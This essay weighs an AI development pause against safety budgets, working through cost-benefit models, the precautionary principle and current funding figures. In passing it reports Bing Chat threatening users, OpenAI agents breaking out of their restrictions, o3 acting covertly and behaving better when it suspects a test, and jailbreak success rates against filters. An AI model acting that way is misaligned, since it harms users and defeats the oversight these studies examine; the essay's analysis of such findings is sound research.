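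Supporters of a pause want developers to provide evidence of safety instead. The 2023 open letter called for protocols that would make advanced systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. Both demands are about the danger, so even if they were met, a government would still not know whether six months without new models would reduce it.

A forum post from June 2024, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, puts that question first. Its writer estimates the risk of ruin at 70 percent but argues that a pause could make sense at 5 percent. If there were a robust argument that a five-year pause would lower the risk from 5 percent to 4, the writer says, pausing would clearly be good. The arithmetic above supports this. A one-point reduction in risk is worth a little more than a year's GDP, so the pause would be worthwhile even if it cost up to about 23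 percent of GDP a year, including lost growth. But the case depends on the robust argument, which the post assumes for the sake of discussion and does not supply.

One reply to the post argues that if campaigners try to stop one model after another and nothing terrible happens, people may come to ridicule the idea of a pause before a truly dangerous model arrives. Acting on weak evidence does carry this risk, and no break-even calculation includes it. But the prediction has not come true so far. Companies ignored the 2023 letter and released much stronger models, yet 48 percent of Americans in the Politico poll of September 2026 wanted a pause.

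### Waiting for proof

Casper and his colleagues object to the demand for proof of danger because they think the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to measure. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount warnings.

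The companies that would be regulated also fund much of the research. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled, and Casper and colleagues see a risk of the same in AI. They point out that a prominent 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. By 1965 doctors had many lung cancer deaths to study, and the industry was disputing evidence that existed. Evidence of an AI catastrophe may be missing because companies conceal the warning signs or because there is little danger. The history of tobacco shows that an industry can abuse the demand for proof, but not which of these explanations is right. Another important difference is that some leaders of AI companies say publicly that their product could be catastrophic.

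Casper and colleagues recommend a milder policy than their criticism might suggest. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules right away, because these produce the missing evidence. The process rules they list include registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

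A pause is a substantive rule, so their argument does not justify one by itself. The 2024 article they criticise called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", and they too would require more evidence for a burdensome rule than for a light one. The two sides disagree about how much evidence a government should need before it forces companies to disclose information. A pause considered only after gathering evidence could still come too late, because the first clear evidence of danger may be the catastrophe itself.

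### The precautionary principle and proportionality

In international law, the precautionary principle supports acting before there is proof of harm. Its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is now a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content.

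Even if Druzin and colleagues are right that the law imposes a duty to act, that does not establish a duty to pause. Under the weak precautionary principle, a lack of proof of the danger is no reason to delay action, but the principle applies only to cost-effective measures. A modest safety budget is cost-effective if it has even a slight effect. Showing that a pause is cost-effective requires separate evidence that it would work and be worth its cost, and the debate lacks that evidence.

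The strong form of the precautionary principle requires a risky activity to stop until its promoters show that it is safe. The 2023 open letter proposed something close to this for the most powerful models. Funding safety research isn't enough under this rule, because development would continue without proof of safety. The rule requires a pause for any serious threat, whatever its probability.

The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an action until it is proven safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that this forbids too much, including many precautions. A pause might lead to catastrophe by letting a careless developer take the lead, and nobody can prove that it won't. If the principle were applied evenly, it would prohibit both continuing and pausing. Its defenders can answer that the burden of proof should fall on people who create a new danger rather than on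 those who try to stop them. But this only assigns blame, and a government still has to choose the course that leaves people safest.

The strong form works in medicine, where a company must show that a drug is acceptably safe before selling it, because clinical trials can settle whether it is. There is no agreed test that could show that a superhuman AI will stay under control. Until there is, a strong rule for AI would amount to an indefinite ban unless the law specified what evidence would end it. The test-triggered pause that Amodei proposed in June 2026 is closer to the medical model because it includes a way for the pause to end.

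Courts in Europe and elsewhere use a test called proportionality to review laws that restrict people's freedom. A judge asks whether the law has a legitimate aim, whether it can help achieve it, whether a milder law would work equally well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit. In its 2000 guidance on precaution, the European Commission also said that measures should be proportionate and should be reviewed as scientific knowledge improves.

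A safety budget restricts almost nobody, so it passes a proportionality test easily. A pause has a legitimate aim, and a court might accept that it could help. Necessity is harder to show, because opponents can name several milder options, including research funding, mandatory tests and pacing. However, a milder option defeats a pause only if it is just as effective. In Gan's model, a company that has already moved compute into safety gains less than one further percentage point by also slowing capability research. Even a tenth of a point would be worth $3.4 trillion if losing control of AI were as bad as everyone dying. A small extra effect can therefore be enough for a pause to pass the necessity step, but its supporters would still have to show that the effect is real.

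### Guarding against the worst case

Some philosophers defend maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. As a general rule this is absurd, since it would stop people from crossing the street to collect a prize. John Rawls argued in 1971 that it makes sense only in special circumstances, and Stephen Gardiner later used those circumstances to define a narrow precautionary principle. It applies only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, to exclude imaginary disasters.

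The first condition arguably holds for AI, because survey answers change so much with how the question is asked. But anyone who relies on this can't use the break-even calculation, which needs a probability. The second condition is more doubtful, because someone with a fatal disease may not be content to wait a few years for better technology, even if a healthy person in a rich country may be. A temporary pause comes closer to meeting this condition than a permanent ban, because most of the gains would still arrive.

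The case for a pause usually fails the third condition. Maximin favours a pause only if pausing rules out the catastrophe. If a secret project or a rival country could cause the same disaster during the pause, the worst case is extinction with or without a pause, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

Maximin does not support a safety budget either. The budget might cut the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 1 percent, but extinction would still be possible, so the worst case would be the same. Because even a four-fifths reduction in risk makes no difference under maximin, the rule is a poor guide when no available measure can eliminate the risk.

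### The Pascal objection

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Critics say arguments about AI share a flaw with Pascal's. If even a small probability of a large enough loss can justify anything, the person who imagines the worst disaster will always win the argument.

The usual reply is that people routinely plan for probabilities of 5 or 10 percent. Many building codes, for example, require engineers to design for an earthquake with about a 10 percent chance of striking within 50 years. In an article from his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), Jones similarly says that even a 1 percent probability justifies economically large measures. His result doesn't depend on trillions of people who may never be born, because he counts only people now alive.

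This is a good reply to the charge that the risk is too small to bother with. It doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the 5 percent has no sound basis, because showing that a small risk matters doesn't show that anyone can estimate it.

The objection is stronger for individual grants. By the same arithmetic, a $1 million grant must lower the risk by about one chance in 3.4 billion to break even. No evidence could distinguish a grant that achieves this from one that achieves a thousandth of it, so almost any project with an imaginable benefit would pass the break-even test.

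A risk can be worth reducing even when its probability is small. American rules for cleaning up polluted sites address lifetime cancer risks as low as one in a million. If every American separately faced such a risk, removing it would prevent about 340 cancers. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would almost certainly save nobody, but if it did make a difference, it would save everyone. An expected-value calculation treats both benefits alike, though many people would rather prevent the 340 cancers.

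A better defence starts with the whole research programme. Suppose $10 billion of safety research would remove a tenth of a 5 percent risk, or half a percentage point. A $1 million grant that did its proportionate share would lower the risk by one chance in two million, about 1,700 times what it needs to break even. That number is tiny because the grant is a small part of a programme with an effect of ordinary size, much as one soldier has little influence on a war that an army can win. The defence fails without good reasons to think both that the programme works and that this grant contributes to it. Funders should also expect disappointment, because the grants with the highest estimated benefits tend to be the ones they have overestimated.

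This objection applies less to an enforced pause than to a single grant, because a pause would be one large act with a noticeable effect, good or bad. The grant needs less evidence to justify it, but its effect is harder to tell from zero.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a new technology brings gains worth 10 if it is safe and losses worth 100 if it isn't, and there is a 5 percent chance that it isn't. Adopting it at once is worth

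0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit from 10 to 9 but lets society learn whether the technology is safe. Society then adopts it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. That is about 4 more than adopting immediately, and this difference is the option value of keeping the decision open.

If society learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble with a smaller possible gain, and waiting is worth only 3.55. Waiting also loses its advantage if mistakes are easy to undo. If society could notice the harm and stop it at a loss of 10 instead of 100, adopting at once would be worth 9. A pause therefore has option value only if the harm is hard to reverse and the time brings useful knowledge. Extinction is irreversible, so the argument depends on learning, which three economic models treat in different ways.

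In the first model, from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society learns about the risk simply because time passes. Each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. With each year that passes without a disaster, society lowers its estimate of the chance of one. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage, and to speed up once people are fairly sure that it's safe.

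In their numerical example, the technology has an initial 20 percent chance of being disastrous, and any disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology would then be unable to switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth justifies more caution here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when the future will be so rich.

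This supports a research pause less strongly than it appears to, because the model is about using a technology, not developing it. The technology improves at the same rate even when nobody has adopted it, so a ban on research has no counterpart in the model. Society would also learn little from a short delay. With these numbers, six months without a disaster lowers the 20 percent to about 19.6 percent under the model's rule for updating beliefs. The damages in the model are losses of output of the kind that disinformation or cyberattacks might cause, and extinction may not be comparable. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse, which is what a safety budget would try to do.

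In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models adoption over two periods. People can discover harm before the second period only if they used the technology in the first, and the more they used it then, the more likely they are to discover it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology yields a benefit of 1 per period and has a 15 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 10 per period. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5, so a planner who ignored learning would refuse. But full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and if it is safe, the planner gains another 1 in the second. With the second period discounted by a tenth, this later gain has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which exceeds the expected loss. The planner should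 therefore adopt fully and at once if adoption is reversible. If it is irreversible, the planner cannot stop after learning that the technology is harmful, and with these numbers the best choice is not to adopt at all.

The same 15 percent supports opposite policies, depending on whether society can reverse course. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and for these his case for learning through use is persuasive. It can't apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to use the lesson, but it may still apply to smaller failures that could come first and serve as warnings. Gans also describes an alternative, lab learning, in which researchers discover harms without releasing the technology. Safety research can provide lab learning, and a pause without it might give society more time but little to learn from.

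In the third model, from *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but doesn't bear all of the harm, and scaling up is irreversible. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more.

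The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the company wants to go faster, the cap stops it. If the company chooses to go more slowly, it may have private bad news or want to wait for more information, and in either case slowing down also serves society. The cap therefore gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows, across a broad range of company interests. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

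A pause is a speed limit of zero, which the model allows only for as long as the regulator's own information justifies it. A moratorium that lasts six months regardless of what anyone discovers doesn't fit the model. The model also doesn't determine where the limit should be now, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate. In hindsight, they think the 2023 letter was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

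Koh and Sanguanmoo made that argument in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions that summer. Their earlier paper gives a reason to be wary of it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) warns about technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. Each year without such harm makes a developer a little more confident, enough to continue even when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. The paper recommends a hard limit on development in this situation, which the regulator changes only when it learns something itself.

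Their 2026 paper also mentions a benefit of delay apart from learning whether a technology is dangerous. Delay gives people time to make the technology safer through new laws or safety research, which may be harder once it operates on a large scale. Each month of a pause is therefore worth more if a well-funded research programme runs at the same time.

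## What cost-benefit studies say about safety spending, and what the money buys

Economists who estimate how much society should spend on AI safety arrive at sums far larger than governments and charities now spend. In the best-known estimate, from 2025, Charles Jones puts the right amount at 1 percent of GDP a year or more in most of the cases he considers. His answer depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which he had to assume.

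### The Covid comparison

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 1.3 million Americans and carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Staying at home and closing businesses cost about 4 percent of American GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as high, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

Jones doesn't lean on this comparison much. He notes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. (In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a 0.44 percent mortality rate.)

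The comparison also leaves out the deaths that the precautions prevented, which were the benefit of the 4 percent cost. The 1.3 million people died despite those precautions. And because the cost was lost economic activity rather than research spending, Covid is a closer precedent for a pause than for more safety research, if it is a precedent for anything in AI.

### How Jones gets from risk to spending

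Removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, and the rest of Jones's argument starts from that figure. Jones then needs to know how much of the risk a given amount of spending would remove.

In his model, people divide their income between consumption *c* and safety spending *x* for a period of about ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(*x*), or the danger has passed. They choose *x* to maximise

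*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction they get from consumption, *V* is the value of the rest of their lives and β discounts the future by about 1 percent a year. The best choice is to keep spending until another dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the extra chance of survival is worth.

Jones turns this into a rule of thumb. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the effectiveness of spending, the risk, and the value of a life measured in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption, and he takes the risk to be 1 percent. For effectiveness, he thinks it plausible that spending 1 percent more would lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.01 percent of its current level. This gives

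0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 percent

The first number carries a lot of weight here, and Jones offers no evidence for it beyond its plausibility.

For the full calculation he uses a formula for the risk that remains after spending:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half, so no amount of spending can lower the risk below 0.5 percent. Jones sets α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones wrote in slides from August 2025 that this would lower the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent, and each dollar would reduce the risk by less than the one before.

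With these numbers, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as high and rises to 23.2 percent if it is twice as high. If spending a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, the share is 7.2 percent. The share also falls, to 12.5 percent, if spending is much more effective than in the baseline, because less money is then needed to remove most of that risk. Including a future generation the same size as the present one raises the baseline share to 29.5 percent.

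Since these inputs are all uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn randomly from wide ranges. The risk varied from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from none to all, and the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP from 0 to 99 percent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, recommended spending was at least 1 percent of GDP in 86.5 percent of the runs.

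The 65 percent is the share of Jones's assumed values for which such spending is worthwhile, not the probability that it is worthwhile. Although the assumed range for effectiveness is wide, from 0 to 99 percent, it still implies that spending a year's GDP would on average remove about half of the removable risk.

### A problem with the size of the answer

The recommended spending exceeds the benefits that Jones's formula predicts. In the baseline, spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. Spending also exceeds the predicted benefits in the other cases.

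| Case in Jones's model | Recommended share of GDP | Risk reduction | Cost per person over ten years | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0.33 points | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.11 points | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0.80 points | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0.07 points | $50,000 | $7,000 |
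| Less effective spending | 7.2% | 0.07 points | $61,000 | $7,000 |
| More effective spending | 12.5% | 0.43 points | $106,000 | $43,000 |

The costs here are based on GDP of $85,000 per person, with no growth. Using average consumption of $56,000 instead would lower them by a third, which wouldn't close the gap in any row.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the model counts ten years of sacrifice as one, which makes safety spending look about ten times cheaper than it is. A sign of this is that Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP, but recommends spending more than twice that.

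The error doesn't invalidate the general argument, but it changes when the argument holds. The next table uses Jones's formula, assumes that half of the risk can be removed, and counts the full cost. It shows what Americans would get from spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years, a total of $8,500 per person.

| Risk within the decade | A year's GDP removes 20% of removable risk | 50% (Jones's baseline) | 80% |
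|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $400 | $1,300 | $2,800 |
| 1% | $1,100 | $3,300 | $7,400 |
| 5% | $5,500 | $16,700 | $37,200 |
| 10% | $11,000 | $33,500 | $74,300 |

At a 1 percent risk, the spending is not worthwhile at any of the three levels of effectiveness. At 5 percent, it is worthwhile at the baseline level but not if the money is less effective. At baseline effectiveness, the risk must be above about 2.5 percent for the spending to be worthwhile. That threshold is lower than the AI researchers' median estimates of 5 and 10 percent, but those estimates have no deadline, while Jones's risk covers only about a decade.

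So the claim that spending 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios, even for people who care only about themselves, is weaker than it looks. It holds only if the risk is higher than Jones's baseline, the return on the money is much better, or people other than living Americans also count. Counting one future generation would triple the values in the table, making the spending barely worth its cost at the baseline.

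### What Jones's critics add

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a conference. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he called it admirably bold but questioned most of its parts. He noticed that the effectiveness figure was weak. With an effectiveness of 0.01, the rule of thumb implies spending about $1,000 a person each year, while the full model recommends about $14,000. The full model's formula makes spending at the recommended level about 27 times as effective as the rule of thumb does.

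Lashkari also doubts the Covid parallel, because Covid caused identifiable deaths and the cost of responding to it was clear. He suggests comparing AI to climate change instead. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting it, which is close to Jones's minimum for AI, and the trends and damages of climate change are much easier to predict.

For the choice between a budget and a pause, Lashkari's most important objection is that Jones treats safety spending as separate from the speed of AI development, even though most proposals for making AI safer also affect how it develops. Jones's list of possible measures supports Lashkari, since the first item in the August slides is "Slow down and invest in safety research?" Jones has also suggested paying for safety research with a tax on AI chips, which would make capability research more expensive. Jones's 1 percent of GDP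 is therefore a limit on the total sacrifice that might be worthwhile, including any slowdown, and not an estimate of what laboratories could usefully spend.

The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*. He says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the first claim, a safety budget buys almost nothing, and the case for spending becomes a case for a pause. But he gives no argument for that claim, and it is too strong. Researchers have methods that make present models behave better, and nobody knows yet whether those methods will work on a superintelligence.

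Lashkari also raises the difficulty that Jones averages over probabilities that nobody can determine precisely. A cautious planner might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. This would favour more spending if only the size of the danger were uncertain. But if the effectiveness of spending is also uncertain, the worst plausible case is a large danger that the money does nothing to reduce, and the best budget in that case is zero.

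Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, asks what governments pay to prevent extinction. Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, uses asteroid defence as her example. The United States spent under $2 billion on it from 2015 to 2024, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that the programme has halved the risk of a strike that would devastate the country. Over ten years, that would lower the risk by 12 in a million and avoid about 4,000 expected American deaths. At a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, the government paid about $0.75 million per expected death avoided, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark.

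This doesn't show that $0.75 million is the right value. Chevalier thinks voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and in a 2023 poll 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid monitoring to be a top priority for NASA. But it suggests that political support for AI safety spending could be weak. If the public valued protection from AI at the asteroid rate, spending 1 percent of GDP a year would have to remove 1.1 percentage points of risk to break even, which is more than Jones's entire 1 percent risk.

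Chevalier also points out that a country that pays for Covid vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, while a country that prevents human extinction protects everyone. Other countries can therefore let the United States pay. They could also respond to American limits on AI by taking more risks. This is a bigger problem for a pause than for a research grant.

### Catastrophe prevention without future generations

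A second study, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* by Shulman and Thornley, reaches a similar conclusion from more cautious assumptions. It argues that the ordinary rules American agencies use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost already support much more spending. This argument doesn't rely on the view, common among philosophers known as longtermists, that preventing extinction matters above all because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

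They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1 percent. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that together these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

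The rest is arithmetic. A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so among 330 million Americans the reduction saves

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 lives

in expectation after rounding. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used in 2021, these are worth $1.27 trillion. Agencies discount benefits that arrive later, and at the high rate of 7 percent a year for ten years the total falls to $646 billion. The measures still pass comfortably. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic, and with that and less pessimistic assumptions about the other inputs the benefits exceed the costs twentyfold.

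AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in this package. Most of the rest would go to preparing for pandemics, including about $122 billion over the decade for a system to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. The result therefore shows little about AI on its own. It does imply that, under the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

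Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They consider a huge number of possible worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. For pandemics they can support the claim with experience, since diseases as bad as Covid have come about once a century and better preparation would presumably stop some of them, but they have no comparable evidence for AI.

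Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should stop well short of extreme sacrifice. If the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government should accept almost any hardship today for a tiny gain in safety. That could mean cutting pensions and medical care to build underground refuges, or paying researchers large salaries to abandon any technology with even a very small risk. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be entitled to. They want governments to fund whatever passes the ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens choose to pay for the sake of future people. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

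They expect this modest policy to provide most of the available safety, partly because precautions overlap. If there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escaped disease ends civilisation, the total risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance reduces that risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

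The same logic applies to adding a pause to a well-funded research programme, if each works without the other. If the research needs more time to succeed, the pause and the research make each other more effective, and the logic no longer applies. Shulman and Thornley include slowing technology among their examples of extreme cost, but they don't test a pause, so their argument doesn't rule out one that passes the ordinary cost-benefit test.

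### What funders spend now

Stanford GSB notes that one percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. There is no reliable total for actual AI safety spending to compare with that figure, because each funder counts something different.

Shulman and Thornley put yearly spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million, but that figure is now out of date. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The running total on Longview's website then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, another funder, plans to donate $100 million this year.

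The largest figures are also the least specific about AI safety. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder in the field, gave away about $1 billion in 2025, but that total covers all causes, and some of its AI grants aren't public, according to the bulletin. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. That money also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes, and even the part called "AI resilience" includes protecting young users and preparing for natural epidemics. In 2024 the foundation gave away $7.6 million, of which about $2 million went to AI safety.

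Public money is scarcer. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as people intend. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported in February 2026 that the fund totalled just over £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That total is not a yearly budget. In the United States, the National Science Foundation offered $20 million for AI safety research in 2023, and Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president were cutting spending on AI risk in the 2026 budget.

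| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion in 2025 | All causes |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 | Health, jobs, communities and AI resilience |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million in 2025 | Donors' money that it directed |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million planned for 2026 | All its donations |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million in total | Alignment research grants |

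Even if every dollar in the table went to AI safety, the total would be less than 1 percent of the $310 billion.

The table leaves out the AI companies, which may spend more than all the listed funders combined. They don't publish comparable figures, and "safety" at a company can mean anything from research on controlling superintelligence to preventing rude chatbot replies. Their promises are also hard to check. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's superintelligence control team had never received the 20 percent of compute that the company pledged, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

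In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on making AI safe and ethical. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They based the target on their judgement about priorities, not on a cost-benefit calculation. One advantage of the target is that safety spending would grow with the industry. If a company's research budget is fixed, meeting the target would also take money away from building stronger models, which would slow development somewhat.

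### Whether researchers could use more money

Much more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that up to $40 billion a year in giving depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the breakout of OpenAI's agents, now runs on a $36 million grant. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year for all causes and asks how much of it AI safety could use well.

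A sudden increase in safety spending would probably not buy very much at first. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in 2025. Dividing Jones's $310 billion among them would give each about $280 million a year. Even at a generous $1 million per researcher, spending that budget would require 310,000 researchers, who would take many years to train. The extra money would mostly raise salaries and pay for weaker projects, at least until more people had entered the field.

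Compute is easier to buy. But some of the most useful experiments need the newest models, which only a few companies have, so a foundation can pay an outside group's salaries without getting it access to them. When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it acknowledged that frontier developers are "uniquely positioned" for this work but added that independent research remains essential, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

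AI might ease the shortage of safety researchers. OpenAI's plan in 2023 was to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human and run many copies of it. If this works, a safety budget will buy mostly compute, and the amount of useful work could grow very quickly. The plan would also mean relying on AI to check AI, and the models good enough to do the research may be close to the ones people fear. A pause could give these assistants time to work, unless it came so early that it stopped companies from building them.

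Some safety research also speeds up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, began partly as safety research. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made models better at following instructions and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

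It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the risk overall. A reader commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, observes that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse, and asks how much each dollar reduces risk in the model. In Jones's formula, any extra spending lowers the risk, so the formula can't represent spending that does harm.

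### What researchers have measured

Researchers can measure whether a safety method changes how a model behaves. In early 2025 Anthropic published a test of filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous requests and answers. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but raised the cost of running it by about 24 percent. Later that year OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model called o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of such behavior in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

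These are large improvements, but turning them into a reduction in catastrophe risk requires several more steps, and each can fail. Take the filters. If every attempt succeeds 4.4 percent of the time, independently of the others, someone who makes 100 attempts will get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.956¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

A filter that blocks 95 percent of attacks may do little against an attacker who keeps trying, or it may do a lot if the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account. Its effect on the risk also depends on how many people want to build a biological weapon and whether they lack the help a model could give.

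The o3 result has another weakness. After the training, the model reasoned more often that it was being tested, which explains part of the improvement. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse when its actions have real consequences.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. NASA could measure how its spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit because astronomers timed the orbit before and after the impact. The risk of an AI catastrophe can't be measured directly in this way. No such catastrophe has happened, and if none ever does, that won't show whether research prevented one, or which research did. Better tests could narrow the uncertainty about particular failures, but converting their results into percentage points of catastrophe risk would still require judgement. Surveys could at least collect that judgement by asking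 experts how much they think spending another $10 billion on safety research would lower the risk.

### How large a budget the studies support

The studies make a good case for budgets several times larger than today's. Spending $10 billion a year for ten years would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or three chances in 100,000. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent would only have to believe that the spending reduces it by about 1/300. The case requires good reason to think that the research does more good than harm, but not a precise estimate of how effective it is. The limited supply of researchers is a better reason to increase budgets gradually than to keep them small.

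Cost-benefit studies don't justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year on AI safety. To break even, that spending would have to remove about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. Safety research may well be that effective, but the studies assume its effectiveness, so they can't be evidence for it. Before committing hundreds of billions of dollars, a government could expand its safety budget in stages and pay for independent tests of whether each stage made the newest models safer.

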